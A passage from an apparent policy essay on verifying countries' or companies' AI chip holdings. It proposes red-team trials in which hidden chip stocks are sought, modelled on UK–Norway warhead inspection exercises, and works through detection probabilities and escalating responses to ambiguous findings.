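Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for red teaming, in which a team tries to defeat the checks. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's chips shows what a check on one company's stock might look like, but it can't be used to measure the method's accuracy, because outsiders don't know how many chips the company really has, as a referee would in a proper trial.

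The work that Britain and Norway began in 2007 provides a model. They studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they reversed their usual roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and British experts playing the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for plutonium. In a second exercise, held in Britain in 2010, Norwegians did the inspecting. The two countries also developed a detector that would show whether an object passed the test without revealing the measurements.

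Playing both roles let each side see which requests a host would find intrusive and which refusals an inspector would find suspicious, without putting real weapon secrets at risk. But the exercises were about weapons the host had presented. A chip trial would also have to include ones the host was hiding. It could work like this:

1. A company or government agency with perhaps 20,000 chips volunteers its whole stock, including stored and rented chips.
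2. A referee gets the full list of serial numbers and confirms it before the trial begins.
3. A red team removes some chips from the declaration and hides them. In some rounds it hides none.
4. The verifiers use records, inspections, satellite images and interviews within a fixed time and budget.
5. They state an upper bound and a level of confidence before the referee reveals the answer.
6. The teams swap roles and repeat the exercise with different hiding places.

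The rounds with no hidden chips would measure false alarms. They would also show how many chips an honest owner can't find.

One round would prove very little. In the earlier example, the combined checks must miss no more than about 21 percent of hidden stocks to bring a 20 percent initial probability below 5 percent. If the verifiers found the hidden chips in all of 13 rounds, they could be 95 percent confident that their miss rate was below that level. If they failed once, they would need 20 successes in 21 rounds for the same confidence. The result would apply only to hiding places like those the red team used.

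A trial would test records and inspections better than it would test human sources. Employees who know they are in an exercise don't risk prison by talking, and a company can't order the national tax office to falsify its records. A small trial also can't reproduce the difficulty of searching a whole country. Two allied governments could test more of this by hiding chips from each other, with their intelligence agencies taking part, although they would probably keep the most useful results secret.

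### When the result is ambiguous

Real checks raise false alarms. If each of the three checks has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest party, at least one will flag such a party 27 percent of the time. If the checks also miss hidden stocks independently of one another, an alarm from at least one check raises the probability of a hidden stock from 20 percent to about 45 percent, which is too high to ignore but too low to justify an accusation.

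Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly forceful responses, which would apply to a chip count as follows.

The verifier would start by asking for an explanation. A missing group of chips may be in a repair shop, or two companies may have used different conversion rates. A permanent commission of experts from both sides, like the one New START had, can deal with such questions quietly.

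If the explanation isn't convincing, the verifier can concentrate on the suspicious site or company, with larger samples, more interviews and more satellite images. Suppose this focused inspection would miss a hidden stock in 20 percent of cases where one exists, and wrongly appear to find one in 2 percent of cases where none does. A clean result would lower the probability of a hidden stock from 45 to about 14 percent, and a positive result would raise it to about 97 percent. These investigations also take up the inspected party's time and money, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

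The next step is to ask for access that the agreement normally rules out. A party that usually unlocks only selected entries in its chip register might, for example, let inspectors compare the whole register with the makers' shipment lists.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the party switch off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation. This would stop a violation on those chips but wouldn't affect hidden ones, and the economic cost would be high. Under an ownership cap, it would be more useful to suspend deliveries of new chips and stop the party from moving the ones it has.

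A party could also commit many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to deter this. Under a cap, the verifier could count all unexplained chips as part of the party's stock, as with silent chips. If the party declared 900,000 chips under a cap of 1,000,000 and couldn't explain another 60,000, it could add only 40,000 more. This rule might punish an honest party for poor records, so the agreement would need to allow for normal losses.

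South Africa's and North Korea's initial accounts both had discrepancies. South Africa provided more records and access, and its main discrepancy shrank. The inspectors asked North Korea for clarification, then for further visits, and finally for a special inspection of the two waste sites. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its refusal didn't prove that it had hidden material, but the board could find non-compliance without that proof because the agreement required North Korea to give access.

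A chip agreement should make refusal a violation in the same way and set short deadlines for each step. The 11 months between North Korea's declaration and the board's finding would be long enough for three 90-day training runs.
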